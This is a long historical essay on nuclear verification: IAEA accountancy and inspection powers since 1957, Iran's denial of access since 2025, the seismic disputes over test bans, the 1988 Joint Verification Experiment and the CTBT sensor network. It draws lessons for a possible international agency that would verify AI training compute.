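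Frequent balances are also less effective against slow theft. Someone who took 150 g a week would have almost a bomb's worth after a year, and no weekly balance would show it. Inspectors can add the weekly balances together, but the smallest loss they could detect this way depends on the kind of measurement error. If each week's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and the smallest detectable loss over a year would be under 40 kg. If one badly calibrated tank caused the same error every week, the errors would add up, and the figure would return to 263 kg.

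Calibration is therefore worth considerable effort, and much of it has to happen before a plant opens. While testing Rokkasho's main measuring tank, engineers found air bubbles collecting under some metal sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The IAEA had the operator cut the sheaths away, at great cost. At Tokai the agency had little or no say in the design, and the equipment it first tried to add afterwards was unusable or inadequate. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that inspectors should be involved from the earliest design stage. This is a fairly good argument for giving inspectors some access before their instruments are finished.

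Cameras and other monitors are meant to detect the removal of material, while accountancy detects that material is missing. Rokkasho has about 70 cameras and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Some track the fuel from the storage pond to the cutting machine, and others check that waste canisters contain solid waste. To steal plutonium, an operator would have to get it past these systems and also keep the loss from showing in the accounts, for example by falsifying them.

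The protection that surveillance adds is hard to measure. Inspectors can calculate the probability that a material balance will detect missing material, but they have no comparable formula for the chance that a plant's own engineers will find a blind spot in the surveillance. Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps. If the monitors had a 50% chance of catching the removal of 8 kg, about one bomb's worth, adding the annual material balance would raise the total only to about 53%, so at a plant this large nearly all the assurance against such a removal comes from surveillance.

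Accountancy also depends on goodwill. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the Rokkasho system, who thought the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" among the agency, Japan and the operator. Inspectors could not count on such cooperation in a country that wanted to cheat.

### Counting items at reactors

Most power reactors are far easier to check. Their fuel arrives and leaves in large bundles of rods called assemblies, so no powder can get lost in pipes, and inspectors can identify each assembly. The IAEA expects a MUF of zero wherever material stays in such units, and any other result means something is wrong.

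*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that inspectors who can confirm that the fuel is still at the reactor can conclude that nobody has diverted it. According to Lyman, about two used assemblies from a common type of reactor contain a significant quantity. The inspectors are therefore looking for two missing objects, each several metres long, rather than a 0.1% discrepancy in a liquid.

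A state could replace fuel assemblies with dummies. But used fuel gives off a blue glow under water, and a special viewer lets inspectors distinguish it from an object that was never in a reactor. If a storage pond contained two dummies and the viewer never missed one, inspectors who checked a random half of the assemblies would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one dummy. Checking about 70% would raise that to roughly 90%. After checking the fuel, inspectors can often seal it in the reactor until the next refuelling.

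Some reactors are harder to monitor because they refuel while running and use many small bundles, which the IAEA counts automatically with radiation detectors. Removing a few rods from an assembly is also harder to detect than removing the whole assembly. Even so, the IAEA can be confident about the fuel at a typical reactor, but it could hardly detect from its accounts the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. Nuclear accountancy is a mature method, but it has never been accurate at every kind of facility. The same distinction applies to AI, since inspectors can count chips, but the computation done on them is more like a liquid, which has to be measured.

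### Material that nobody declared

Even perfect accounts cover only the material recorded in them. A state could put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor and turn some of it into plutonium, and the books would still balance because every recorded fuel assembly would be in place. The IAEA has other instruments to detect this, including one that tracks a research reactor's power output to check whether its operation fits its declared purpose.

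Material accountancy does not cover a secret plant, which has no ledger to check. Stieff Research and Development Co.'s *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a study from the 1970s, pointed out that the IAEA's founding statute did not deal with finding clandestine facilities. It attributed the omission to governments, which would have seen intelligence work by an international body as infringing their sovereignty. Governments left the job to their own intelligence agencies, and Iraq exploited the gap until 1991.

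The IAEA's conclusions still reflect this limit. In the early 2020s it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. It was still evaluating whether 60 others had undeclared material. Another 45 had not brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and the agency vouched only for their declared material.

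## Case history: the IAEA's powers and tools since 1957

The IAEA had formal inspection rights for five years before its first inspection, and most of its instruments came later. It is therefore the main precedent for founding an AI agency before the tools are ready. But the powers it could use in practice also grew slowly, and since the early 1990s states have sometimes not let it use its best tools.

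| Date | Powers | Tools | Which was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Broad inspection rights, which apply only where a state agrees | None | Powers, on paper |
| 1961–62 | Rules for small reactors | Visits, records and design checks | About level, because small reactors are easy to check |
| 1965–68 | Rules for reactors of any size, reprocessing plants and fuel factories | Little equipment | Powers |
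| 1971–72 | Agreements covering all of a state's peaceful nuclear material | First portable meters, seals and automatic cameras | Powers |
| 1980 | Little change | Neutron counters, better cameras, an analytical laboratory | About level at reactors, powers ahead at large plutonium plants |
| 1991 | A right to special inspections, hardly ever used | No good way to find secret sites | Powers |
| 1992–95 | The same right, reaffirmed | Environmental sampling, plus satellite images from member states | Tools |
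| 1997 | Additional Protocol, which states may decline | Sampling as a regular method | About level where states accept the protocol |
| Since 2025 | A legal right of access in Iran, which Iran does not honour at bombed sites | Mature instruments | Tools |

### Broad rights and nowhere to use them

In the 1940s, American planners considered leaving nuclear plants in national hands and sending in international inspectors. They rejected this as too weak and proposed an international authority that would manage nuclear energy itself. The governments that founded the IAEA settled for inspectors. According to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), they knew what they were giving up but thought an imperfect system was better than none.

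Few people expected much of the tools. US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that up to 10% of nuclear fuel production could easily go unaccounted for even under strict inspection, according to a slide presentation from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

The legal rights were more impressive. The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the nuclear material under their care. But Bytchkov and Carlson explain in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that these rights are not "self-executing". A state first has to sign a safeguards agreement. The Statute provides for agreements covering material or equipment the agency supplies, and deals between countries that ask the agency to check them.

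The IAEA Statute also lets a state request inspections of its own activities. Fischer, who had helped draft the Statute, asked in *Safeguards* what nation "in its right mind" would do that. The clause later became the legal basis for inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). This is a small argument for writing broad powers early, since a clause that looks useless may matter later.

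At first the agency had very little to do. President Eisenhower had wanted it mainly to reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four tasks he had in mind was likely to begin soon. Grumm, a former head of the safeguards department, reports in the 1987 retrospective *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and no budget of its own.

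The IAEA probably lost influence because it had no working system of checks. In 1958 the United States was deciding who should check its nuclear exports to Western Europe, where six countries had just set up their own body, Euratom. Fischer points out in *History of the IAEA* that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive system of checks, while the IAEA was applying none anywhere. The United States chose Euratom, which kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. But Fischer thinks perhaps the most important reason for the choice was the wish to bind West Germany into a united Western Europe, so better tools might not have changed the decision.

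In September 1958 Japan proposed that the IAEA take over the checks on its nuclear trade with the United States. The Americans agreed to make the change only "when the Agency is prepared to undertake this service". The governments did not propose consultations on the change until 1961.

### Practising on small reactors

The agency's first safeguards covered a small Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium fuel. Japan and Canada wanted to put the inspection clauses into practice. The agency's Board of Governors approved the arrangement by 16 votes to 2 in January 1959, after several days of argument. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), the Soviet Union compared safeguards to a "spider's web" that would ensnare developing countries. India distrusted international control of its young nuclear industry.

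General rules took two more years. The Board approved them in January 1961 in INFCIRC/26 ("INFCIRC" is short for "information circular"). They applied only to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, mostly research reactors.

A companion document on the conduct of inspectors returned to states much of the power that the Statute had granted the agency. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The state could reject an inspector, choose the inspector's airport and route, and send its own officials along. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked by the idea of foreign inspectors entering what were then their most advanced research and industrial sites.

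Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to check the design of a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. That year the United States also invited the agency to practise on three research reactors and one power reactor, so it could test its procedures on different kinds of plant. The American invitation is probably the clearest nuclear example of early access helping inspectors to learn. It was easy to offer because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not need to prove otherwise.

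Crude methods, such as counting fuel elements, were good enough for most of these early sites. Jennekens (2010) recalls in *IAEA Safeguards* that before 1970 the agency mainly checked fuel elements for research reactors and fairly small amounts of natural uranium.

The agency's powers then grew for political reasons. In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. Fischer attributes this to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. By 1968 a new set of rules, INFCIRC/66, covered almost every type of nuclear plant except those that enrich uranium. According to Grumm, the agency introduced its first instruments for measuring nuclear material on site only after 1970.

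Countries that supplied nuclear technology had the leverage to make others accept inspections. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and every agreement required safeguards. India accepted IAEA inspections only when it became clear that it could not get American technology without them.

But these agreements covered particular reactors and fuel, not whole countries. *IAEA and International Safeguards* notes that India could therefore make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in facilities that no IAEA agreement covered, while the agency inspected nearby facilities in the same national programme.

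### A treaty with blanks for engineers to fill

The NPT came into force in March 1970. It required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including any it had produced itself. That year the agency had 40 inspectors, who made 172 inspections in 22 countries.

In 1971 the Board approved INFCIRC/153, a model agreement for the treaty. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and feared industrial espionage. They also resented that the treaty exempted their American, British and French competitors. To win them over, the negotiators confined routine inspections to plants a state had declared, and to agreed "strategic points" inside them. Fischer calls both limits crucial, and Iraq later hid its weapons programme outside them.

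The fear of spies also increased the demand for instruments. If states wanted fewer inspectors visiting, the agency had to rely more on seals and cameras. *Historical overview of international safeguards* (1983) lists a greater emphasis on instruments among the new features of INFCIRC/153. So the terms of access partly determined which tools the agency needed, and nobody could have known those terms before the negotiation.

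The agreement also called for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it gave no numbers for either term, so nobody could yet measure the goal. Grumm calls turning these terms into figures a stumbling block. The work took several years, with help from an outside advisory group, and ended in a compromise between what governments wanted and what inspectors could achieve.

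In effect, governments had signed an agreement with blanks that technical experts filled in later. An AI treaty could also leave blanks, for example for how accurately an agency must estimate training computation. The risk is that the figures will be unattainable, as they were for accountancy at large reprocessing plants.

The agency was lucky to have about five years to prepare, because Japan and the main Western European countries without nuclear weapons did not ratify the NPT until 1975 and 1976. But the workload then grew faster than the agency could recruit and train people. The table uses Grumm's figures.

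| Year | Safeguards staff | Inspectors | Inspections | Annual spending | Plutonium under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 7 | 0 | 0 | No separate budget | None |
| 1970 | 70 | 40 | 172 | About $1 million | About 1 tonne |
| 1980 | 270 | 120 | Not given | $18 million | About 80 tonnes |
| 1986 | About 440 | 190 | 2,050 | $38 million | 158 tonnes |

The number of inspectors tripled in the 1970s, while the amount of plutonium grew eightyfold. Plutonium per inspector rose from about 25 kg in 1970 to 670 kg in 1980, though much of it was in used fuel, which is easier to check.

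Grumm says the equipment then on sale proved inadequate, so the agency had to develop its own with help from several member states. By 1980, 18 years after the first inspection, it had neutron counters ready for field tests, cameras working in pairs, seals that were harder to tamper with, and a laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria to analyse samples from the field. By 1986 more than 325 surveillance systems were in operation, and inspectors measured nuclear material on site in 36% of their inspections.

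### Who built the instruments

The IAEA's history only partly supports the idea that a weak agency can develop its own tools. Much of the early research took place in national laboratories, notably at Karlsruhe in West Germany and Los Alamos in the United States in the late 1960s. Since the late 1970s, member states have also given the agency equipment, money and expert staff through formal support programmes.

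Trials at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant followed this pattern. In 1977 the United States and Japan issued a joint statement on reprocessing. From 1978 to 1981 the two countries, France and the IAEA tested safeguards techniques at the plant. According to Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA, 2016), one task covered the area where used fuel arrived, using surveillance cameras, an underwater camera and a crane monitor. Japan's support programme continued some of the work. The IAEA took part and published a report, *Tastex* (1982), but the initiative had come from the US and Japanese governments, and the plant belonged to Japan.

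The agency still depends on this help. Its development plan, *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012-2013*, acknowledges that the work would be impossible without technology, funds and expertise from member states. Under the plan, the agency aims to improve its methods and leaves basic science to others.

The sums can be modest. Britain contributed more than £5 million to over 35 tasks between 2021 and 2024, according to the UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024*. That is roughly £140,000 a task. Japan's support tasks, listed by JNMCC, include providing the agency with a statistician and a chemist at no cost, and training inspectors at the Rokkasho plant.

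The agency's own staff worked out how an operator might divert material from each type of plant and which measures would detect each route. They wrote standard procedures, trained inspectors and set up a section to criticise the department's own inspection reports. The agency also gave the laboratories a customer for equipment such as cameras that resist tampering by plant managers, who had no use for such equipment themselves.

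A weak AI agency could probably do similar work by specifying what a monitoring device must withstand, borrowing engineers and testing prototypes in data centres that governments volunteered. But it would have to ask the United States and China to supply the tools for inspecting themselves, a problem the IAEA largely avoided. Fischer writes that the effectiveness of safeguards has largely depended on American initiatives and support. The United States was paying for inspections mainly of other countries, because the NPT does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept any.

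### Special inspections need an address

Routine inspections under the 1971 system were limited to declared sites, but the agreements also gave the agency a right to special inspections, which could go further. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that officials saw these as a measure for exceptional circumstances. Many people thought states would accept only routine visits. The agency was also short of staff, and nobody had developed methods for finding undeclared material.

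In June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor near Baghdad and tried to justify the attack by casting doubt on what safeguards could detect. The IAEA rejected this criticism, and its Board reaffirmed its confidence in safeguards. Ten years later, after the Gulf War, inspectors given exceptional powers by the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large undeclared nuclear weapons programme, which routine safeguards had missed.

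The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection in Iraq throughout this period, but to use it the agency needed a reason for suspicion and a place to send the inspectors. The accounts of declared material provided neither. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, according to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*. This made it politically easier to request one but did not help the agency work out where to look.

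In North Korea the agency obtained that information. It had recently begun to use environmental sampling more regularly. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water and plants, and a laboratory tests the samples for traces of nuclear material. Mayhew writes that samples proved North Korea had carried out undeclared reprocessing. This gave the agency its reason for suspicion, and American satellite photographs of two apparent waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre helped it identify where to look. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

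The demand did not get inspectors into either site, but it did turn a technical discrepancy into an open refusal. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that under INFCIRC/153 the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, without having to prove that the state is making a bomb. The Board reported North Korea that April.

This clause makes imperfect tools much more useful, since inspectors need only enough evidence to justify a question that the state must then answer. An AI treaty could copy the clause, but an innocent state may also refuse to answer, as Iraq did in the later 1990s to protect its leader rather than a weapons programme.

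The agency has often relied on governments for its leads. In late 2002, for example, China confirmed that it had sold natural uranium to Iran in 1991. The agency then reported that Iran had failed to declare 1,800 kg of it, according to Larrimore's *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. An AI agency with a right to special inspections would probably need similar tips from intelligence services, at least until it could locate hidden data centres itself.

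### From sampling to the Additional Protocol

After Iraq and North Korea, the agency had a method for detecting secret work but limited rights to use it. In December 1993 it began a two-year review called Programme 93+2. Its staff divided the proposed improvements into those that existing agreements permitted and those that needed new legal authority. The agency started on the permitted ones in 1995. A committee of member states negotiated the rest as the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

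In this case, inspectors had used environmental sampling in two difficult countries before governments agreed to wider access, so the negotiators knew what it could do. Mayhew gives much of the credit for the agreement to the shock of Iraq and North Korea, which created political support, and some to years of consultation and a committee that kept to technical and legal detail. Sampling alone would probably not have been enough, but it gave governments something specific to authorise. This is the nearest the IAEA has come to a phased mandate, although no treaty had set out the stages beforehand.

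Sampling also suits nuclear work unusually well because the work leaves physical residue, and a finished AI training run leaves no comparable residue. A note printed with Fischer's 2007 article, Nuclear Safeguards, reports that the agency's laboratory could identify femtogram amounts (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of elements such as uranium and plutonium. A state that wanted to hide past work with plutonium would therefore have to remove almost every trace of it from the building.

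States can decline the Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Larrimore, who helped write the uniform inspection criteria the agency adopted in 1991, concedes that they suited states that wanted to comply, but they were not enough for Iraq, North Korea or Iran.

### Iran since 2025

In Iran the agency has good instruments and a legal right to use them, but it still cannot check what matters most. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 since the attacks. Inspectors did return to many undamaged facilities, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power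 plant.

The main concern is Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified the stock before the strikes, and Iran has not said what happened to it. It may be enough for as many as ten nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). Weighing the containers and measuring their enrichment is routine work, but inspectors have to be on site to do it. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan a day before the 2025 war. The agency has never inspected it or verified its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

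The loss of access also makes earlier measurements less useful. Nobody has checked the seals and cameras at the bombed sites for about 18 months, so inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium again. If they found less than before, they might struggle to tell whether Iran had hidden the missing uranium or the bombs had buried it.

Inspectors have not yet returned. An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 provided for IAEA supervision, and Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen." But in August Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to damaged sites until a protocol for inspections in wartime conditions was approved, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

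At the Security Council in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access, calling it "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By 13 November the agency was asking only for "incremental steps", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Eslami again rejected the agency's demands at the end of the month and wanted the strikes condemned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

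Iran's position has some basis, since bombed buildings can be dangerous and Iranian leaders may fear that the inspectors' findings would help the next attacker choose targets. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle now prevents access.

The IAEA already has legal authority in Iran but no means of making Iran honour it, and neither order of building an AI agency would remove that problem. People who want legal authority to come first are still sometimes tempted to cite Iran, because it shows how little good instruments achieve when inspectors are denied access.

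### What one agency's history can prove

For decades, the IAEA's safeguards had no counterpart. In 1985, the publisher's description of Fischer's *Safeguarding the Atom* still called them the world's only attempt so far to verify an arms control agreement by systematic on-site inspection.

The IAEA's early years are enough to show that an inspectorate can start work, learn and gain further powers without mature tools, but not that its early powers produced the tools. Bytchkov and Carlson trace the agency's emphasis on accountancy to methods that countries had already developed for their own use. If governments had founded the IAEA ten years later, its accountancy might have been just as good, but tamper-resistant cameras would probably have arrived later, because few people other than foreign inspectors needed them.

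The IAEA also had advantages that an AI agency might lack. Nuclear material is radioactive, so inspectors can detect and identify it. Many countries wanted reactors and fuel that only a few suppliers could provide, so the suppliers could insist on inspections in return. AI chips might give exporters similar leverage over countries that import them, but much less over a country that can make its own.

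Above all, the IAEA had time to develop its tools and powers. It began with research reactors that contained little nuclear material, years before most of the large plutonium plants opened. It had a reasonable set of specialised instruments 18 years after its first inspection, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the Statute. An AI agency could also practise on small data centres, but rival governments are already worried about the largest ones.

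## Comparison cases: test bans, chemical and biological weapons, and warhead checks

Other arms-control efforts developed verification technology and legal authority in a different order from the IAEA. Nuclear test bans are the most useful comparison because governments negotiated three of them while facing the same technical problem of detecting an underground explosion and judging its size from a distance.

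### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. They thought they could detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground explosions were harder because they send out seismic waves much as earthquakes do. The scientists also had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada (a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They still recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the network's British designer expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the events it couldn't identify.

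New data soon undermined the estimate. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. A US Air Force seismologist then testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

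In the meantime, the two sides haggled over inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States was asking for 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, accusing the West of wanting to send in spies, then offered two or three again at the end of 1962. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. President Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on procedures, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

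Daley points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a reason to refuse inspectors that was unrelated to testing. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, the negotiators avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because the treaty allowed underground tests, it needed no on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

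The failed talks did lead to funding for better tools. In 1959 a US government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million. The Defense Department's research agency ran the resulting programme, Project Vela, which included a plan for a standard seismic network. That network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They could do this without the Geneva network, which would have made monitoring about ten times better still.

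No complete ban followed until 1996. If poor seismology had been the main obstacle in 1963, one would expect a treaty around 1970. The wish to go on testing was probably at least as important. Burr and Montford describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only an energetic test programme could keep America ahead, and their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued during the dispute that advances in seismology had already made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

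### A limit that legal tests seemed to break

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), his secretary of state then raised the figure because the Pentagon insisted on at least 150. The limit did not apply until spring 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger weapons first. An AI agreement with a delayed start date would invite a similar rush of large training runs.

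Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were observing it. The United States checked Soviet tests from outside the country by using the magnitude of each explosion's seismic waves to calculate its yield, the energy released. The conversion formula came mainly from American tests in Nevada, where the deep rock is hot and absorbs much of the wave energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

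Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two sites, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. To avoid this error, analysts first subtract a correction from the magnitude. The table shows what the same test would look like with different corrections.

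| Correction to the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the US government adopted the magnitude correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence then available pointed to at least 0.4. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the official reviewers wanted to be sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. This caution made false accusations much more likely. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, an error of only 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

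President Carter's administration protested privately about the apparent violations. From 1981 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) used the charge to argue against the treaty. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), prepared for Congress, found that only about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the limit, and even that count depended on the method. About as many American tests looked illegal when measured the same way. All the estimates lay within the scatter expected if both countries were complying.

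If a state tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. The negotiators partly foresaw this and allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year under what became known as the "whoops" clause.

Officials also misread the random error. They described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a state that set off 300 kilotons could not control the direction of the error. It would have less than one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or below, and an equal chance of a reading above 600.

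Better analysis can shrink random error. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of

2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5.

Seismologists still needed Soviet explosions of known yield to correct for bias, which combining methods does not remove. The treaty's protocol required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect. Even prompt ratification might not have settled the matter because, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields it received.

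The same bias could affect a limit on training computation. Suppose inspectors count chip-hours and assume that chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, when a rival's slower network holds them to 25%. They would then estimate a legal training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 1.28 × 10^25, above a limit of 10^25, and would overestimate every other run on that network by the same proportion. To correct the bias, each side would carry out a training run of known size while the other measures it. Negotiators should require these calibration runs before ratification.

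Negotiators could avoid converting seismic magnitude into explosive yield by limiting the quantity that inspectors measure, but the limit may then restrict one party more than another. In 1960 the United States proposed allowing underground tests up to magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that threshold. American experts thought it corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site. A cap on chip-hours would similarly allow more computation to a country with better chips.

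### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan's administration rejected seismic monitoring as too inaccurate and wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic stations could be just as accurate once somebody had calibrated the Soviet site.

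In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute. They designed a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment to the thaw in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

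The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, but the State Department insisted that the test had been legal. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. Van der Vink and Paine tell this story to mock CORRTEX, though one explosion is weak evidence about which method is better. The episode does show why a government should want its own facilities measured before it insists on a strict reading of a threshold.

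The US Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the success of the experiment. If so, a joint technical trial made a legal commitment possible.

Van der Vink and Paine disagree, arguing that Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did not want further limits on testing and used the dispute over measurement to delay them. CORRTEX needs advance notice and a prepared hole, so it cannot catch secret tests under a complete ban. A Pentagon official who had recently left office wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this as an advantage.

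Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two accounts are not independent. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported American scientists' seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But the physics of the bias does not depend on their politics, and Evernden, a government seismologist, had helped to demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s. Most plausibly, the experiment gave the two governments a respectable way to end the dispute once they wanted one.

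The dispute also lasted so long partly because it was public. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) advises states to take compliance worries to a confidential joint commission early, because positions harden once an accusation is public. The advice is based on the collapse of a missile treaty in 2019, but it fits this case too. The first apparent violation of an AI threshold may be an error in the conversion factor, and it would be much easier to withdraw a private question than a public accusation.

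### A sensor network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) followed long technical preparation. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. Although it had no treaty to support, the group ran international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Richards and Zavales describe the design for the last trial, with about 20 groups of instruments and 30 single stations. It was expected to provide much better detection than the denser network of 1960.

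The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. By early 2026, 178 states had ratified it and nine of the 44 still had to ratify, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories founded a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to get the verification system ready. The commission has very little authority. It has no right to inspect anything or declare that a state has broken the treaty, and it passes its data to governments, which draw their own conclusions. Even so, it has built a network of about 300 sensor stations (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Some measure waves in the ground, the oceans and the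 air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The commission has also rehearsed on-site inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

The commission's work is the best evidence that a weak international body can build verification tools, but the commission was weak only in its powers over states. It had money, because the signatories pay annual contributions, and a precise assignment, because the treaty lists the stations and their locations. It also inherited two decades of international trials and the research Vela had funded. The commission turned known methods into a working global system, which is valuable but much easier than inventing them.

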